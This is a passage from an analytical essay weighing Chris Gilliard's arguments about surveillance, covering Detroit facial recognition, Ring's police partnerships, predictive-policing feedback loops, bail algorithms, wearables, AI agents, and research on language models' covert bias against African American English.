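The police were also at fault, because officers were supposed to look for evidence beyond the software's match and in these cases did not find enough. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, said in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Williams and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one. Those rules address the cause of his arrest, and a court can enforce them. They are a serious argument against the view that regulation cannot help,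 though Detroit adopted them only after Williams had spent a night in jail and sued.

More accurate matching would do less about another risk that Gilliard raises in *Caught in the Spotlight*, being "correctly identified but falsely implicated". If a camera correctly places a man near a burgled house and the police treat his presence as a reason to suspect him, the accuracy of the match would not help him and might make the police more confident.

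The essay also complicates Gilliard's earlier argument about hidden judgement, because here he objects to surveillance that people can see too. It describes Project Green Light, a Detroit scheme that put cameras and flashing green lights on businesses that stay open late. By the time he wrote, it had more than 500 cameras. Gilliard thinks the lights signal to residents that the surveillance is "on them, not for them". A resident writing in Sojourners described hanging heavy curtains to keep the green pulse from a funeral home out of the bedroom. Visible cameras do at least give residents something to organise against, and opposition in Detroit grew quickly.

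### Voluntary sharing

Ring began courting police departments as early as 2016 with parties, free food and discount codes for officers who promoted its cameras, according to WBUR's *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes*. Amazon bought the company in 2018, and Ring then launched Neighbors, an app on which people post videos and warnings about their area. *Amazon’s Ring Partners With 400 Police Forces* (Kelleher, 2019) reported that 405 agencies were using the app's police portal that August. The digital rights group EFF counted 1,403 partner agencies in 2020, and by 2023 there were about 2,600.

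Through the portal, police could ask camera owners for video. They had to cite a case and limit the request to a particular time and area. Owners could choose which clips to share, refuse, or opt out of all future requests. Ring and the police present this as the main safeguard. *Amazon's Ring Around Neighborhoods Sets Off Privacy Concerns* (Forliti and O'Brien, 2019) also includes examples from police of how the footage helped them. In Arcadia, California, officers caught three burglary suspects at a house and used the owner's Ring clips to identify a fourth. In Coon Rapids, Minnesota, police posted doorbell footage of a man stealing a 150-pound wooden eagle, and the owner got the eagle back within hours.

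Owners were not always as free to refuse police requests as Ring suggested. Green Bay, Wisconsin, gave away cameras on condition that recipients hand over any video the police requested, and dropped the condition after Forliti and O'Brien's news agency began asking about it. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson told Scott that people find it very hard to refuse a direct request from the police. In 2021 Ring made departments post their requests publicly instead of emailing owners. The following year it admitted that it had given police footage without the owner's permission 11 times in six months, in what it called emergencies. Police with a warrant could always go to Amazon for footage. More fundamentally, an owner cannot consent on behalf of people walking past. Gilliard observes in *Caught in the Spotlight* that homeowners would probably balk if police asked to put a camera on every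 house, yet they welcome the same cameras when Amazon sells them.

Coon Rapids declined to join Ring's programme and instead kept its own private list of residents with cameras, whom officers could contact after a crime. The police still got their evidence without promoting a brand or joining Amazon's network. This is close to what Gilliard's concession about basement servers would allow, and it suggests that the police would lose less from abolishing the partnerships than from abolishing the cameras.

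### Whether the doorbells prevent crime

Gilliard told Forliti and O'Brien in 2019 that "Amazon is profiting off of fear." He later told UVA Law that there was no empirical evidence that Ring keeps people safe. If he is right, abolition can be justified with far less proof of harm.

Ring's own evidence that its cameras reduced crime was poor. The company pointed to a Los Angeles neighbourhood where burglaries fell by 55% in the six months after a tenth of homes installed its cameras. But crime rises and falls for many reasons, and in a small area a few burglaries can change the percentage a lot. In a pilot in West Valley, Utah, Kelleher reported, crime fell in the neighbourhood with more Ring cameras but fell further in a nearby control neighbourhood. Arcadia's burglaries dropped by 25% in the year after it began subsidising cameras, but the official who gave the figure said it was hard to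 know how much of the drop was due to Ring.

Research on public cameras is stronger and more favourable. The criminologists Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues reviewed 40 years of studies in 2019 and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime. Cameras also worked better when staff watched them live. Doorbell owners are usually asleep or at work rather than watching, so the result may not apply to doorbells. But it contradicts Gilliard when he extends his claim from Ring to surveillance cameras in general. His argument that Britain would be the safest place in the world if cameras worked is weak because Britain might have had more crime without them.

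Cameras could also help solve crimes without preventing any. Gilliard cites the journalist Cyrus Farivar, who asked 40 police departments that partnered with Ring whether the cameras helped solve crimes, for a 2020 NBC News report. Thirteen had made no arrests from Ring footage, 13 confirmed that they had made some, and most of the rest didn't know.

Even a real deterrent might not make a neighbourhood safer. Chelsea Binns, a criminal justice professor who defends the partnerships, told WBUR that burglars broke into every house on her block except hers, which she partly credits to her cameras and warning signs. If she is right, they may have protected her house by sending the burglars to her neighbours. Researchers would need to compare whole neighbourhoods to find out, as the West Valley pilot tried to do. Gilliard's claim is fair if it means that nobody has shown that Ring reduces crime,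 but not if it means that research has ruled this out.

### Who looks suspicious

Gilliard told VICE in 2019 that white residents often fail to recognise Black neighbours as neighbours, and that systems like Neighbors "codify that". Engineers had made the same mistake about him at the copier. On Neighbors, a user who mistakes a neighbour for a stranger can send video of that person to thousands of people, labelled "suspicious".

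VICE's reporters reviewed more than 100 posts from the area around their Brooklyn office over two months. Most of the people users reported as suspicious were people of colour. One post showed six young people climbing a stairwell, some with backpacks, under the title "6 gang members going to the roofs". Commenters urged the owner to call the police, and Ring removed the video after VICE asked about it. The review suggests racial bias, but many people of colour live in the area, and the reporters did not compare the people in the posts with those who walked past the cameras. The stairwell video is clearer evidence because nothing in it supported the accusation.

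Police also read some of these suspicions. The Markup's *Amazon’s ‘Neighborhood Watch’ Might Be Turning Police Officers Into ‘Reddit Moderators’* (2023) found that one Los Angeles officer had received more than 10,000 emails from the app in 18 months. Lam Thuy Vo, who worked on the investigation, told WBUR that richer and often whiter neighbourhoods have more cameras, so their residents' complaints reach the police more often. This imbalance could distort policing even if no user were prejudiced.

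### Safeguards that a company can withdraw

In early 2024, Ring stopped handling police requests for footage, an apparent win for its critics. Its founder, Jamie Siminoff, had left the year before. He returned in 2025 and reversed the policy through a partnership with Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. Police can again ask owners for video, and Axon reviews the requests and stores what owners send. Siminoff said that each request needs an active case number and a time limit, and that police cannot see who declined. These protections are sensible, but Ring chose both to end the requests and to restore them, which is a good reason to doubt any safeguard that exists only as company policy. It is also an argument for a law, which would stop short of abolition.

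In October 2025 Ring announced a second partnership, with Flock Safety, whose cameras read the number plates of passing cars for thousands of police departments. Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025) attacked the deal at once, but most of the public anger came after a Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026 for Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for a lost dog through a neighbourhood's outdoor cameras. Gilliard told 404 Media, in *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet*, that Ring was trying to "put a cuddly face on a rather dystopian reality". In a statement quoted by Futurism, Ring replied that it had built in strong privacy protections and that owners decide case by case whether to share what their cameras find.

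Finding dogs is a real benefit, and the advertisement claimed more than one reunion a day. Critics fear that Ring or the police will use the same network to find people. That is a prediction, but Ring had already begun testing Familiar Faces, which recognises visitors the owner knows. Ring cancelled the Flock deal within a week of the advertisement, before the two companies had linked their systems, according to The Berkeley Beacon's *No, Ring, surveillance isn’t neighborly vigilance*. It kept Search Party, and Wilmot (2026) reported in *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates* that the feature would reach Britain in October along with the Neighbors app.

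Flock has since faced both remedies in this dispute. *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* (Duffy, 2026) reported that the company added auditing tools in August 2026 to curb police misuse. By October, the backlash had reached statehouses, where responses included bans, according to *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026). Ring's opponents were still appealing to its customers that month, when the campaign group Fight for the Future urged owners to switch off or cover their doorbells on Halloween to avoid recording trick-or-treaters.

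## Gilliard's later view of machine learning

In a 2022 essay for Wired, "Crime Prediction Keeps Society Stuck in the Past", Gilliard attacked the software that police have bought to forecast where crime will happen. He argued that algorithms trained on records of racist policing will repeat it and leave no opportunity for change. In his 2018 essay, he described software as giving cover to people who were still prejudiced. But a crime forecast can discriminate even if every officer now using it is fair, because the records reflect earlier officers' decisions.

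Old records are a problem for any forecaster, but Gilliard's title makes the stronger claim that prediction keeps society where it is. This is true only if new data fail to correct the old. A feedback loop can prevent that correction, and simple arithmetic shows when it does.

### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second, perhaps because they used to patrol the first more often. The department has one patrol, which records one crime a day wherever it goes, and nobody else reports anything. If software always sends the patrol to the district with more records, it goes to the first district every day. After 100 days the records stand at 160 to 40, and after 1,000 days at 1,060 to 40. The gap grows without limit, and the department never discovers its mistake because it no longer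 patrols the second district.

A more sensible program would divide patrols in proportion to the records. Over the first 100 days, the patrol could then expect to record 60 crimes in the first district and 40 in the second, bringing the totals to 120 and 80, still a 60:40 split. On average, new data from this loop neither enlarges nor corrects the original disparity.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this process as draws from an urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. When two districts have equal crime, the long-run split of patrols is random, and its probabilities depend only on the starting records. If the records start at 60 and 40, the first district's share averages 60% and will usually land between 50% and 69%. If they start at 6 and 4, the average is the same, but about one time in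 four the second district ends up with most of the patrols. A few chance arrests early on can therefore determine where police go for years.

The result is worse if crime rates differ even slightly between districts. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a patrol that has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other. Visits to the second district produce slightly more records, which lead to more visits, until nearly all patrols go there. Crime reports from residents reduce the effect but don't remove it, since people can call the police from a district that has no patrols.

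Ensign and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to discard more of the crimes that patrols discover in the places they visit most. In the 60:40 example, the program would keep 40% of the discoveries from the first district and 60% of those from the second. Both districts would then add records at the same rate (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6), and the split would drift towards 50:50. So a predictive system does not have to keep society stuck in the past. But the remedy assumes that patrols are equally good at finding crime in both places. If officers search people in one district for things they ignore in the other, the program will treat that difference in policing as a difference in crime.

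### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

PredPol, for years one of the biggest sellers of crime forecasts, treated crimes somewhat like earthquakes, with each one temporarily raising the expected crime rate nearby. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them, although survey-based estimates suggested drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, its forecasts increasingly favored the places it had already targeted.

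PredPol's defenders objected that its customers fed it crime reports rather than arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. That answers the objection, but drug crime is still close to a worst case. Drug users and dealers, unlike burglary victims, have no reason to call the police, so drug records depend heavily on where officers look.

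The best field test is less favourable to Gilliard. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas where burglary, car theft or theft from cars was forecast. Either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, had chosen the areas, and the officers didn't know which. Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but more crime happened there too, and the racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly.

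The Markup (2021) pointed out that PredPol's founders had run this study. A more important limit is that algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, so any records that the algorithm's patrols added would also have been available on analyst days. Such a trial can detect an immediate change in whom officers arrest, but it can't show how following the software for ten years would affect a city. Brantingham and his co-authors also acknowledge that they compared the software with ordinary policing and didn't test whether ordinary policing was fair.

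*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used a 300-day simulation based on Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol with "hot spots" policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever crime has recently been concentrated. PredPol was generally fairer and more accurate. But its distribution of police between neighbourhoods grew less equal in every scenario, and its bias usually grew faster than that of the older method.

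The direction of the bias also depended on the data. PredPol's predictions shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards white ones when it used all recorded crime. This is good evidence that feedback loops occur and that they don't always work against Black residents. It also weakens the case for only getting rid of prediction software, because a department that returns to hot-spot policing will still have a feedback loop.

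Nevertheless, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland banned it in January 2021.

### Predictions that could empty cells

A forecast can also give officials a reason to leave somebody alone. In "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two computer scientists studied bail in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. They trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court. In their simulation, it could have cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% with no rise in missed court dates, while also reducing racial disparities among those jailed.

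Bail data have the same gap as data from the unpatrolled district, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers got around this partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom released far more people than others. They could see from the lenient judges' cases what happened to defendants whom stricter judges would probably have jailed.

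This result is hard to reconcile with Gilliard's general argument. The algorithm learned from a past in which judges jailed many low-risk people, yet by predicting what defendants would do instead of copying the judges, it found a way to jail fewer. Missed court dates also depend less than arrests do on where police patrol. But the algorithm still used defendants' criminal records, which depend on policing, and the reduction in jailing was simulated. The actual effect of predictions depends on how officials use them. In "Assessing Risk Assessment in Action" (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson found that releases increased only slightly after Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

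### The watch and the ankle monitor

Before his Wired essay, Gilliard was already criticising tracking that people buy, as opposed to police forecasts, which they don't ask for. In *Caught in the Spotlight*, he compared a Fitbit with a court-ordered ankle monitor, and elsewhere he made the same comparison with the Apple Watch. Real Life's *Luxury Surveillance*, an essay he wrote with the digital-studies scholar David Golumbia, defines luxury surveillance as surveillance that people pay for and whose tracking they see as a benefit. Its opposite is imposed surveillance, though people on ankle monitors often have to pay for those too. Gilliard joked to UVA Law that the Apple Watch collects a lot more data than the ankle monitor.

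Gilliard made the comparison to show buyers that these devices would eventually harm them too. He had found that many people would not give up a device when told that it harmed Black people, women or trans people. They answered that they still needed to get their packages. He thinks they assume they will always be "on the right end of the camera". In a 2022 essay for The Atlantic, quoted in IAPP's *Op-ed* (2022), he wrote that employers, governments, stalkers and domestic abusers were already using such devices against people.

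Gilliard told Navaroli that the Apple Watch and the ankle monitor are "essentially the same technology". He was right about the sensors, but a court stands behind the ankle monitor, and a man who takes his off may go to jail rather than just lose his step count. Gilliard and Golumbia recognise this difference, but argue that voluntary tracking can become compulsory. In workplace wellness schemes, for example, an employer can call the tracking voluntary and still charge more to workers who refuse. Gilliard expects more of this, and cites body cameras for shop and hospital workers and Amazon's planned smart glasses for its staff.

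It is harder to show that the luxury version makes people accept the imposed one. American courts were ordering electronic monitoring in the 1980s, decades before the Apple Watch, so the fashion for wearables can't have started it. Wearables may have helped it spread, but Gilliard doesn't measure whether they did.

He also doubts that buyers get much for their money, and told UVA Law that the research he had read found no strong link between trackers and better health. The evidence is more favourable, at least for exercise. In The Lancet Digital Health, Ferguson and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier reviews and concluded that trackers lead people to walk about 1,800 more steps a day and lose about a kilogram. But in a two-year American trial that Jakicic and colleagues published in 2016, dieters who received a wearable device lost less weight than those who didn't.

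Gilliard is developing the argument in a book for MIT Press, also called *Luxury Surveillance*. *Chris Gilliard*, a profile by the privacy group EPIC, gave the book's publication year as 2025, but Navaroli still described it as forthcoming in mid-November that year. 404 Media's undated podcast *Luxury Surveillance (With Chris Gilliard)* also calls it "upcoming".

### From autocomplete to agents

Gilliard spoke to UVA Law in 2023, when ChatGPT was only months old. Like others, he called it "a super complex autocomplete", and he worried that it would fill the internet with hate speech and misinformation. He was also annoyed by the people promoting it. He said that OpenAI didn't need help with its hype and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wasn't paying him to help. He objected most to the idea that once a company releases a product, everyone else must learn to live with it.

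"Autocomplete" was a fair description of the mechanism, because a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. But the term has become a poor guide to what such models can do. Developers now also train them by rewarding success at whole tasks, and the resulting systems do long pieces of professional work and original research. Gilliard told Navaroli in 2025 that he had never used ChatGPT and never would, so he was not well placed to notice the change.

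As a writing teacher, Gilliard would object even if the software worked well. He thinks people find out what they believe by drafting, so students who let a machine write the draft miss the thinking, and better software makes that more tempting. A 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues gives him some support, although it concerned mathematics. In their experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils, those who practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4 solved more of the practice problems, but then did 17% worse than other pupils in an exam without it. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this harm, which suggests that the tool's design matters as well as whether pupils use one.

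By November 2025 Gilliard was more concerned with surveillance through generative AI. He told Navaroli that technology companies used to offer people a service in exchange for some surveillance. He calls that deal a lie, because the surveillance went much further than users knew. He argues that companies now present the surveillance itself as the benefit, claiming that a device will improve people's lives if they let it watch them sleep and listen to them talk to their partners.

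He extended this to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, drawing on remarks by Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. Gilliard said he didn't know how well agents worked or ever would, but that if they did work, the extent of their surveillance would be "unprecedented". An agent that books a holiday may need its user's calendar, messages and bank card, and it becomes more useful with more access. Agents do now work, so that condition has been met. The harm still depends on who keeps the data, and companies could limit it by processing data on the user's own device or deleting it quickly.

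Companies can also use agents on people who never chose to use one. Dupré (2026), in *Y Combinator "Customer Surveillance" Startup*, reported on Outlit, a firm whose agents constantly watch its clients' customers and compile dossiers on them. Outlit treats this constant watching as its selling point and predicts that every company will soon do the same, though the prediction is a sales pitch. Its clients sell to other businesses rather than to the public.

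### Footage that nobody watched

Police and companies have always recorded far more than they could look at. Gilliard told Navaroli that untold hours of police body-camera footage have gone unwatched because no department would pay people to watch them, and that the promise of generative AI is that it can review all of it. He thinks this would remove a protection that depended only on the cost of labour.

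In Dallas, for example, AI cameras on garbage trucks have photographed more than 21,000 properties since April 2026 and given each a "blight score" for things like weeds and overflowing bins, according to Wright's *Big Brother on Wheels* (2026). The postcodes with the most flagged violations were concentrated in the poorer south of the city. The scoring might be biased, but people with less money and time might also have untidier gardens, in which case most warnings would still go to poor households even if the scoring were accurate.

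The trucks also show a problem with using feedback loops as an argument against surveillance. If inspectors go only where neighbours complain, their records will be as lopsided as those of the two districts. A camera that passes every house would largely solve that problem by watching everyone, which Gilliard would still object to even if the data were perfectly fair.

Peter Diamandis, the founder of the Xprize Foundation, welcomes that prospect. Novak (2026), in *Xprize Founder Insists All the New Tech That's Surveilling Humans Makes Us*, reports that he predicts 40 billion connected devices by 2030, all feeding AI, and believes people behave better when watched. Sometimes they do, as when drivers slow down for speed cameras. But in Washington, DC, researchers randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 police officers and reported in 2019 that the cameras had no detectable effect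 on the use of force or on complaints. Gilliard told UVA Law that police had found many ways around body cameras, and that nobody trains cameras on employers who steal wages. "Surveillance always finds its level," he said, meaning it ends up serving whoever already has power.

People don't always accept new technology. Digital Journal's *Europe eyes battle over 'pervert' AI glasses* (2026) says alarm about camera glasses peaked in Europe that summer, especially in Britain, alongside reports that Meta was developing facial recognition for them. When Navaroli recalled that public shaming had put people off Google Glass, Gilliard replied that it could happen again.

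### Prejudice against a dialect

Language models also allow a direct test of Gilliard's older claim that technology makes racism harder to see. In "AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method linguists have used since the 1960s, in which listeners judge the same speaker in two languages or accents without knowing it is one person. The researchers gave models, including GPT-4, short texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like without mentioning race.

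The models associated the African American English texts with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", and matched their writers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted about 69% of defendants who used African American English and 62% of the others. In hypothetical murder cases, they sentenced 28% of the first group to death and 23% of the second. No court decides cases this way, so the figures measure a tendency in the models, not harm to defendants.

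When Hofmann's group asked the models directly about Black people, the newer ones gave mostly positive answers. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make answers more acceptable, had improved the models' statements about race without removing the prejudice against the dialect. A company that tested its model only with such direct questions would have concluded that it was fair, and a job applicant whose cover letter the model marked down would have been even less likely to notice the prejudice.

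This closely fits Gilliard's claim, except that researchers could expose the prejudice by changing the dialect while keeping the meaning, the kind of test that Kleinberg's group had said algorithms make possible. Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond one dialect and a few old models. Bai and colleagues (2025) tested eight models that developers had trained to avoid expressing prejudice, and found that they still made stereotyped associations about race, gender, religion and health. Bui and colleagues (2025) extended the dialect test to German and found that every model they examined was biased against dialect speakers. In their tests, though, the bias was stronger when the prompt openly labelled someone a dialect speaker than when the model had to infer it from the writing, so developers had not removed even the prejudice that is easy to find.
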